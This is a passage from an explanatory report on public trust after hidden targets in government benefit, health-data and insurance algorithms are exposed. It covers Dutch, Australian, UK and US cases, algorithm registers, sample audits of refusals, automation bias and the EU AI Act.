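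| Quarter | Trust in parliament | Trust in politicians | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 43.7% | 31.5% | Mostly before the pandemic |
| Spring 2020 | 58.3% | 44.4% | First wave of COVID-19 |
| Late 2020 | 58.3% | 43.2% | Report on the affair |
| Early 2021 | 53.3% | 40.4% | Resignation and general election |
| Spring 2021 | 41.0% | 32.8% | Disputes over forming a new government |
| Late 2022 | 25.0% | 21.1% | New government in its first year |

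Trust in parliament fell by 5 points in the quarter of the resignation and by 12 in the next. Van der Meer and Den Ridder (2025), in *Vertrouwen in de politiek*, call the rise in 2020 a rally effect, in which a sudden outside threat temporarily increases trust in the authorities. They attribute the low trust since 2021 partly to the benefits affair and the handling of earthquake damage from gas extraction in Groningen, which weakened the idea that government is impartial. They also cite politicians' failure to deliver on housing, nitrogen pollution and migration, and the large amount of time politicians spent on disputes with one another.

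These causes are hard to separate. One of the disputes in spring 2021 was over notes from the coalition talks that suggested finding a position elsewhere for Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped to expose the affair. Someone who lost trust that April could have been reacting to the affair, to how politicians treated Omtzigt, or to both.

Elections also affect trust, because people whose party wins or joins the government tend to trust politics more. NOS (2025), the Dutch public broadcaster, reported that trust in national politics rose to 44% in 2024, shortly after a new cabinet took office. A year later, after that cabinet collapsed, 68% of people had little or very little trust. The polling panel changed between the two surveys, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

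### The prime minister's standing

The affair did little visible damage to Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned over it. Soon afterwards, Otjes wrote in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that neither Rutte nor his party had suffered in the polls, and that the party seemed likely to gain seats. It won the election in March. Kester (2021) reported in *Onderzoek*, a poll published the day before the resignation, that 51% of respondents had much or reasonable trust in Rutte's cabinet, and only a minority held the cabinet mainly responsible.

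Otjes points out that many people thought Rutte had managed the pandemic well. Parties of the left and right had also supported the measures against fraud at first, so angry voters had no obvious opposition party to turn to. The polls are strong evidence that exposure does not automatically ruin a leader. They are weaker evidence about trust in institutions, because a person can stop trusting the tax office and still prefer Rutte to his rivals. They also do not show how popular he would have been without the affair.

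### Trust in the agency that paid the benefits

If people blamed the organisation that wronged the parents, trust in that organisation should have fallen most. Every year since 2010, the tax authority's benefits division, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, has asked recipients to mark its performance out of 10. The table compares these marks, from Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025), with annual figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*.

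| | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in parliament | 53.2% | 30.4% | 24.6% |
| Trust in politicians | 39.7% | 23.8% | 21.2% |
| Trust in civil servants | 49.7% | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| Recipients' mark for the benefits agency | 6.50 | 6.27 | 6.93 |

The agency's mark fell from 6.64 in 2019 to 6.03 in 2021, its lowest point. The share of recipients who gave it a failing mark of 5 or less rose from 17% to 31% over the same period. This is a clearer sign of damage than the figures for parliament, because the agency's mark did not rise during the pandemic as trust in parliament did. But the mark had also dropped to 6.10 in 2015, with 31% giving a failing mark, long before the affair became a national scandal, so a fall of this size can have other causes.

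By 2025, recipients gave the agency its highest mark in the series, while trust in politicians was at its lowest since 2012. The agency's switch to a different panel of respondents in 2023 may explain part of the recovery in its marks. Even so, the two trends differ too much for dissatisfaction with the benefits service to be the main reason for the long decline in political trust. They also fit the OECD's finding that experience of everyday services is more closely associated with trust in the civil service than in national government.

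A study can miss a fall if it starts too late. *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), by the research firm Panteia for the finance ministry, concluded that benefit recipients' experience stayed fairly stable from 2021 to 2024. That is a fair description of those four years, but most of the fall had already happened by 2021.

### The parents themselves

Surveys of all recipients include many people who were never falsely accused. Between August and October 2021, 1,085 parents who had registered as possible victims answered a survey about their lives since the repayment demands, which averaged about €27,000 by their own account. Van der Grient and Kay (2021) report in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag* that 64% had little or no trust in government, including about a third who had none. Only 12% still trusted it, and these were the parents least harmed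 by the affair.

In Kanne and Driessen's survey earlier that year, 45% of the general public had little or no trust in government. The 19-point gap does not measure the affair's effect on parents, because the surveys used different scales, trust fell across the country in the months between them, and the parents may already have trusted government less than other people did before the affair. The survey of parents may also have understated their distrust, because staff from the government's compensation agency conducted the telephone interviews and parents with repayment demands of €80,000 or more seem to have been under-represented.

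The parents with the worst losses trusted government least, as would be expected if the affair caused their distrust. This is better evidence than the comparison between the parents and the public. However, severe debt could have produced some of the distrust without any secrecy, and none of these parents had answered the same questions before the demands arrived.

In July 2021, members of parliament Azarkan and Van Raan proposed that the government measure the parents' trust every quarter (*Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*, 2021). Quarterly measurements could have shown whether compensation restored their trust.

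### Australia before and after Robodebt

Flew argues that Robodebt damaged trust in government, but national surveys show no obvious fall. In the Australian Election Study, a survey of voters after each federal election, about 26% said in 2016 that people in government could be trusted, when the automated system was just starting. The figure was 25% in 2019, a few months before the department stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and 30% in 2022, after the settlement with victims but before the Royal Commission reported.

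Trust was already very low when Robodebt began. The survey also takes place only about every three years, and both a change of government and the pandemic came between 2019 and 2022. Even a large loss of trust among several hundred thousand people might barely change the national average. If 3% of adults had received a false debt and half of them had stopped trusting government, the national figure would have fallen by at most 1.5 percentage points.

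### Opting out of health-data sharing in England

Behaviour can reveal reactions that surveys miss. In 2021, NHS Digital, which then managed England's national health data, announced that it would collect records from general practitioners (GPs) for planning and research. After a campaign against the plan, the number of people who opted out rose from just over 107,000 in May to nearly 1.3 million in June, according to figures from The Observer cited in Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. The June figure is roughly 2% of England's population, and the health service delayed the plan.

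A national opt-out stops the health service from using a patient's confidential information for purposes such as research. A type 1 opt-out stops that information from leaving the patient's GP practice for anything except their own care. Adding the two totals would double-count patients who registered both. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* reports type 1 opt-outs as the number of times a code appears in GP records, which may not equal the number of patients.

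A large number of people opted out in June 2021, but several things other than distrust could have contributed to the rise. People learned from news coverage that they could opt out. Some, including people who had distrusted the health service for years, may have acted quickly because the data collection was about to begin. Others may have trusted their doctor and objected only to possible commercial use of their data. *NHS national data opt outs* (Tazare, 2024) analysed weekly totals by age, sex and region, which can show who opted out and when, but not why.

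A low number of opt-outs is also weak evidence of trust. Official figures since the surge put national opt-outs at around 5% of patients, but *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, refers to 20% of people who believe they have already opted out. If both figures are right, most people who think they have opted out have not. A national opt-out also stays on record until the patient changes it, so the total can remain high long after the anger has faded.

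In a survey reported in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52% on average. They were also more likely than average to support using patient data to improve digital tools. The organisation interprets opting out as informed caution and a wish for control. That may be true of many people, but some of these respondents probably never registered an opt-out. Women in the survey were less likely than men to say they had opted out, whereas official statistics show the opposite.

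The opt-out is even less useful for measuring reactions to the NHS Federated Data Platform, supplied by the American software company Palantir. The platform combines information that hospitals and managers use to run services. In February 2026, replying to a petition for an opt-out, the government said that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform because the data supported direct care, were legally required or were anonymised (Parallel Parliament's *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*). Patients who object to Palantir therefore have no effective way to refuse that could be counted. If opt-outs rose after news about the platform, some patients might be protesting, while others might wrongly believe they had withdrawn their data from it.

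Official explanations of the opt-out have also changed. The National Data Guardian (2026), who advises the health and care system on confidential information, responded to the Not With My NHS Data campaign with a statement about contractors' access to part of the platform. She originally explained that the opt-out did not apply because the platform was used only to support care, but on 28 July she removed the discussion of the opt-out as outside the statement's scope.

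Organisations that use health data and privacy campaigners disagree about what more openness would do. UK Biobank, which runs a large health study, and others expect an awareness campaign to reduce opt-outs from GP data. medConfidential expects the opt-out rate to rise towards 20%, as people discover that the refusal they thought they had made does not exist. Comparing opt-outs before and after such a campaign could show which prediction is right, but not whether trust had changed, since someone who registers an old objection may trust the NHS as much as before.

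### Trust in American health care to use AI

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) analysed a national survey of about 2,000 US adults. Around 66% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted the health system in general were more likely to trust its use of AI, while knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

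The survey took place in mid-2023, before STAT's report on nH Predict and well before Medicare's WISeR trial, so its results show that many Americans were already wary before either. They could serve as only a partial baseline for later surveys, because respondents were judging their health care system rather than an insurer or Medicare. A patient might trust her hospital to use AI to read a scan but distrust a company that earns money when it refuses her injection.

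### Whether distrust changes what people do

Some of the Dutch parents said they were afraid of the government and no longer dared to apply for benefits. Van der Grient and Kay suggest that distrust may have led some parents to refuse official help they needed. Among recipients more generally, Panteia found people who were afraid to spend their benefits in case the government demanded them back. This fear is reasonable even for someone who trusts the agency's intentions, because the system pays in advance based on estimated income and corrects the amount afterwards.

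The number of people who go without benefits because of distrust is unknown. Panteia estimates that more than €1 billion in benefits went unclaimed in 2021, compared with €15.5 billion paid out. Self-employed people, older people and those with limited language or digital skills were especially likely to miss out, so complexity probably explains much of the total.

The Dutch figures offer little support for Braithwaite's prediction that mistreated people would become less willing to cooperate. Dienst Toeslagen asks recipients to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how acceptable it is to deliberately try to get too much in benefits. The average rose from 1.76 in 2020 to 1.97 in 2022, but it had been almost as high in 2017. It then fell to 1.53 in 2023, when the panel changed. The question measures attitudes rather than behaviour, and people who cheat may not admit that they approve of cheating.

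Van der Meer and Den Ridder conclude from the wider literature that trust makes people more likely to follow government rules, including rules they disagree with. Much of the recent work concerns COVID-19 measures. They also report that distrust encourages protest and voting for new or radical parties. Some of this conduct can help correct an institution. A demonstration, for example, may force it to change, whereas a missed medical appointment mainly harms the patient.

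The strongest evidence that exposing a hidden aim can change health behaviour comes from two cases that did not involve AI. In one, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972, withholding effective treatment while letting them believe they were receiving care. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared older Black men with other groups before and after newspapers exposed the study, accounting for how close they lived to its victims. They found that older Black men saw doctors less often and died at higher rates after the exposure, and estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men.

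In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children of different ages in different districts and found that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with weak support. The Taliban had used the news in propaganda against vaccines, so the estimate combines the effects of the discovery and the propaganda.

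Both studies support the view that people may avoid even useful care after discovering a serious deception. They do not show how people would respond to a hidden cost target. Leaving men untreated and using a vaccination campaign for espionage are much worse betrayals than ranking patients by the wrong measure, and the communities that learned of them already had reasons to distrust the authorities.

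### Isolating the effect of a discovered aim

National averages of trust reflect elections, health emergencies and other news as well as the discovery of hidden optimisation, so researchers need a comparison group. WISeR operates in only six states, so Medicare members elsewhere could serve as one. Comparing surveys of both groups from before and after January 2026 could help estimate whether the programme reduced trust. But because CMS announced the payment rule in advance, the study would mostly measure reactions to the programme rather than to the discovery of something hidden.

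To isolate the effect of concealment, researchers would also need to study places that used the same system openly. Suppose some hospitals never used a cost-based score, some told patients about it from the start, and others kept quiet about it until a newspaper revealed it. The invented figures below show average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Hospitals | Before the news | After the news | Change |
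|---|---|---|---|
| Never used the score | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Told patients from the start | 57 | 50 | −7 |
| Kept quiet until exposed | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The 4-point fall among hospitals without the score would reflect general events, including publicity about hospitals elsewhere. The second group lost 3 points more, which would reflect renewed attention to a score that patients had already heard about. The third group lost a further 7 points, which would come partly from learning about the score at all and partly from learning of it through exposure instead of from the hospital. Patients in the second group had learned about the score years earlier, and their trust may have fallen then, which could be why it starts lower in the table. Measuring that earlier loss would require a survey from before the first disclosure.

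Hospitals that choose secrecy may also be worse run in other ways, so researchers would have to check that trust had moved similarly in all three groups beforehand. An agency that has to notify patients about a system they did not know of could reduce this problem by sending the letters in random order over several months. Researchers could then compare trust among people who had received a letter and people who were still waiting. They could also compare missed appointments, vaccinations and opt-outs, which would reveal changes in behaviour even among patients who never answer a survey. News of the letters would spread to people still waiting, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

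## Ways of revealing and correcting a hidden aim

An agency can notify patients about a scoring system only if it knows which systems it runs. Several governments have therefore set up public registers in which agencies describe the algorithms they use.

### What a register entry reveals

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments since 2024, applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. According to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each record has a short summary for the public and a longer part for specialists, which covers the tool's expected benefits, the model's task and output, the supplier's role, human review, appeals and known risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

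An honest record of the American cost score would have revealed its aim, because the model's task was to predict spending. The guidance's invented example, a tool that allocates school places, even lists the quantities it maximises and minimises. But an agency can describe how a model works by entering only its type, such as a neural network. The fields on suppliers cover a company's role, its access to data and the type of procurement, but not how the company earns its fee. A complete record could therefore list a contractor without showing that it profits from each refusal.

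UK procurement law requires an authority to set and publish at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million. The public can then see what the authority measures, but not necessarily what it pays the contractor for.

The UK repository had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 it had grown to 125. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a private compilation, counts 136 records from 73 public bodies. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every eligible tool they had identified by March of that year. This did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, such as NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the liver scheme.

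Nobody outside an agency checks whether its list is complete. Agencies write their own records, no regulator approves them, and there are no penalties for failing to update them (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*). When the official repository held only seven reports, a rival register that campaigners had compiled from investigations listed 55 tools, according to Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent*.

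The Dutch register is larger, with 1,450 descriptions and 513 participating organisations on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Coverage is uneven. Utrecht had published 45 descriptions, Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined. Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) estimated that the register held only 2% of government algorithms after two years. The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025, so if the estimate was right, the government had about 34,000 algorithms, and the 2026 entries would still cover less than 5% of them. This comparison is harsh because it counts all government algorithms, while the government gives priority to registering those that have a real effect on people.

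Progress on those has also been slow. In 2025 the tax office had 84 algorithms that it classed as having such an effect and had published 35 entries, according to a finance ministry letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The separate benefits agency, which inherited the childcare benefits affair, did not plan to register its own until 2026. Parliament has asked the government to consider making registration a legal requirement.

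Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register give a description of the system, the type of impact assessment and whether it is in use. According to one entry, the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to help it prioritise new care providers. Patients can learn from the entry that this system exists, which is often the hardest thing to discover.

Other countries' registers have similar gaps. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Registers rarely had fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation. The 23 kinds of information it compared include procurement, but not how a supplier is paid. Australian agencies must publish a statement about their use of AI, but many of these statements are hard to find or contain little useful information, according to ADM+S's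 *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

China's system has much stronger enforcement. Companies that fail to register a public-facing algorithm may be unable to launch it, and regulators receive a detailed security assessment. But the public sees only a brief summary, and the system is aimed at companies rather than government agencies.

There is little evidence that registers lead to corrections. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists an evaluation in March 2026 of whether UK records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results. Higher trust would be a poor test of success, since an accurate entry about a bad system should lower it. A better test would be how often an entry led someone to find a fault and the agency to fix it.

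### How the known cases came to light

In most of the cases described so far, the important facts came from outsiders or investigators with legal powers, not from a register.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time since the system or target began |
|---|---|---|
| Red health codes in Henan | Depositors who compared codes, then journalists | Days |
| Contracts and delays in WISeR | A digital-rights group that requested records and then sued | 8 months |
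| Police access to TraceTogether | A question in parliament | About 10 months |
| Inadequate notice in Arkansas | Disabled people who sued | About 2 years |
| False waiting times in Phoenix | A retired doctor, then the inspector general | About 3 years |
| Liver score's effect on young patients | A patient group before launch, then a newspaper | Over 5 years until wide publicity |
| Concealed legal doubts about Robodebt | A Royal Commission | About 8 years |

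The depositors found out quickly because they could compare their codes with those of other travellers. A patient who gets a refusal or a low score usually has nobody to compare it with. Journalists can sometimes make up for this by finding former employees, as STAT did when it reported the target for nursing-home stays about three years after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

The routes also differ in their powers. A reporter can publish an allegation but cannot compel anyone to answer it. A lawsuit can force an agency to release records or stop using a system, though it needs claimants with time and legal help. Inspectors can demand records and select cases themselves, which let them measure the true waits in Phoenix. A Royal Commission can also question ministers, but Australia's started work after the unlawful debts had stopped.

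The times in the table are shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out every aim that nobody has discovered. Discovery does not guarantee correction either. Arkansas replaced its method with another that wrongly cut people off, and the liver score had still not been replaced two years after the newspaper report. Cohen and Guariglia conclude from the WISeR records that government use of automated decisions needs stronger legal limits, which would not depend on someone suing each time.

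### Tracking an outcome that earns no reward

Measuring a system against its own target cannot establish whether it has served its purpose. Someone has to track a result that neither the agency nor its contractor is rewarded for, which in the case of the four-hour emergency target was deaths.

The outcome should be chosen before the programme starts, so that nobody can pick a favourable one afterwards. A separate body should collect the data under fixed definitions, which also makes relabelling easier to detect. If managers' bonuses later depend on the outcome, it becomes another target and the agency needs a new check.

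A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when it uses a good outcome measure. In Camden, New Jersey, a programme of nurses and social workers helped patients who had been in hospital repeatedly. Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to ordinary care, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Admissions among patients in the programme fell by 38 percentage points in the six months after they joined, but they fell by a similar amount among those receiving ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the others had returned to hospital.

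The programme had selected people at an unusually bad time, and many would have improved without it. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Without a comparison group, the organisers could have mistaken this improvement for success.

An agency that reviews treatment requests could create a comparison group by approving a small random share without review. This is easier to justify than withholding care, because those patients get what their doctors recommended. The comparison would miss patients whose doctors have stopped submitting requests, so the agency could instead exempt randomly chosen clinics from review and compare all their patients with those at other clinics.

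### Estimating wrongful refusals from a sample

An agency can estimate how many refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample. Suppose a contractor has refused 20,000 requests. The agency draws 400 at random and asks independent doctors to judge each against the coverage rules. They find that 60 of them, or 15%, should have been approved.

Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. For a sample of n cases in which a share p is wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

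1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%, which means between 2,300 and 3,700 wrongful refusals. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of refusals, so a national programme needs a sample only slightly larger than a state's.

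The margin of error covers only chance in which cases were sampled. If the doctors recognised every wrongful refusal but also misjudged 5% of the justified ones as wrongful, a true rate of 10.5% would be measured as about 15%. Two doctors could judge each case separately, without knowing the contractor's decision. Including approved requests among the cases would help to hide that decision and would also reveal wrongful approvals.

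The inspector general of the US health department has shown that auditing a random sample of decisions is practical. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's staff reviewed a random sample of about 250 prior authorisation refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The review measured errors that the insurers' own totals could not show, but it was published almost three years after the refusals. To correct a contractor promptly, an agency would have to repeat the review every few months and tie the contractor's pay to the result.

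### Whether human reviewers and appeals catch errors

Many safeguards rely on an official to overrule the software, which automation bias would make less likely.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. Participants assessed teachers after receiving a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow the advice more when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from a human or an algorithm.

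A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm and did not find the ethnic pattern either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, a scandal can improve human review, although the experiment cannot show how long the improvement lasts.

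*‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar tendency among Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers would catch an error that looked wrong to them but might miss one that confirmed a prejudice. The same tendency may be why the doctors who reviewed the American cost score corrected so little of its disparity, though they also faced administrative limits.

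These experiments do not reproduce the pressure on a reviewer who has hundreds of cases or whose manager expects refusals. Reviewers could make the check more independent by recording their own decision before seeing the software's, but none of these experiments tested that.

Appeals are a separate safeguard, but few people use them. In a 2018 report, the inspector general's office found that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of Medicare Advantage refusals between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers reversed about 75% of those appealed. Patients may be too ill to appeal, may not know they can, or may assume the insurer is right.

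Combining these figures with the 13% from the later sample gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct. Out of 100,000 refusals, about 13,000 would be wrong, but people would appeal only 1,000 and win 750, so appeals would correct about 6% of the errors. The true share could be quite different, because the two reports cover different years and the earlier one includes refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received. Still, a low number of appeals is not evidence that few refusals are wrong.

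### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or reclaim them. Most duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

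Public bodies will then have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and register that use. They will also have to tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them, and assign human overseers who understand automation bias. A person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These rules would make it much harder to hide a system's existence, but they do not specifically require an agency to publish its contractor's pay formula. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a calculation like Robodebt's.

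In the United States, federal rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's own circumstances. CMS has told insurers that software may assist with this judgement but cannot replace it. Since January 2026, insurers must also give a specific reason for refusing prior authorisation and publish yearly figures on approvals, refusals and appeals. Those figures will show which insurers refuse most, but not which refusals were wrong.

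Several states go further. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a qualified clinician may make that decision. Texas and Arizona have since adopted their own restrictions. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage, so these laws do little for its members. The laws also rely on clinicians to exercise independent judgement, and an insurer can technically comply while giving them too little time to do so.

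### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam tried to meet most of these standards before relying on an algorithm. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. In the model's Algorithm Register entry, the city told the public that the model used 15 pieces of information and had learned from past applications, and that an employee would check its selections. It also announced a pilot from April to July 2023, after which it would decide whether the new method was better for residents.

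Early tests showed biased results, and the city revised the model. In the pilot on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

The city's own testing seems to have been decisive, rather than the register or outside pressure. The city had limited the pilot to a few months and left itself free to stop. Its openness mattered more afterwards, when it answered a records request by giving the journalists several versions of the model and data on how each had evaluated applicants. This let outsiders examine the failure about two years later.

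One city's decision is not enough to judge how often testing leads an agency to abandon a model, especially as Amsterdam is unusually committed to disclosure, with 69 entries in the national register. An agency that had promised savings from its model, as Australia's government had from Robodebt, would have found the model harder to give up. Abandoning Smart Check also left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate. Their past decisions had helped to train the model, so any bias in those decisions could continue without it.
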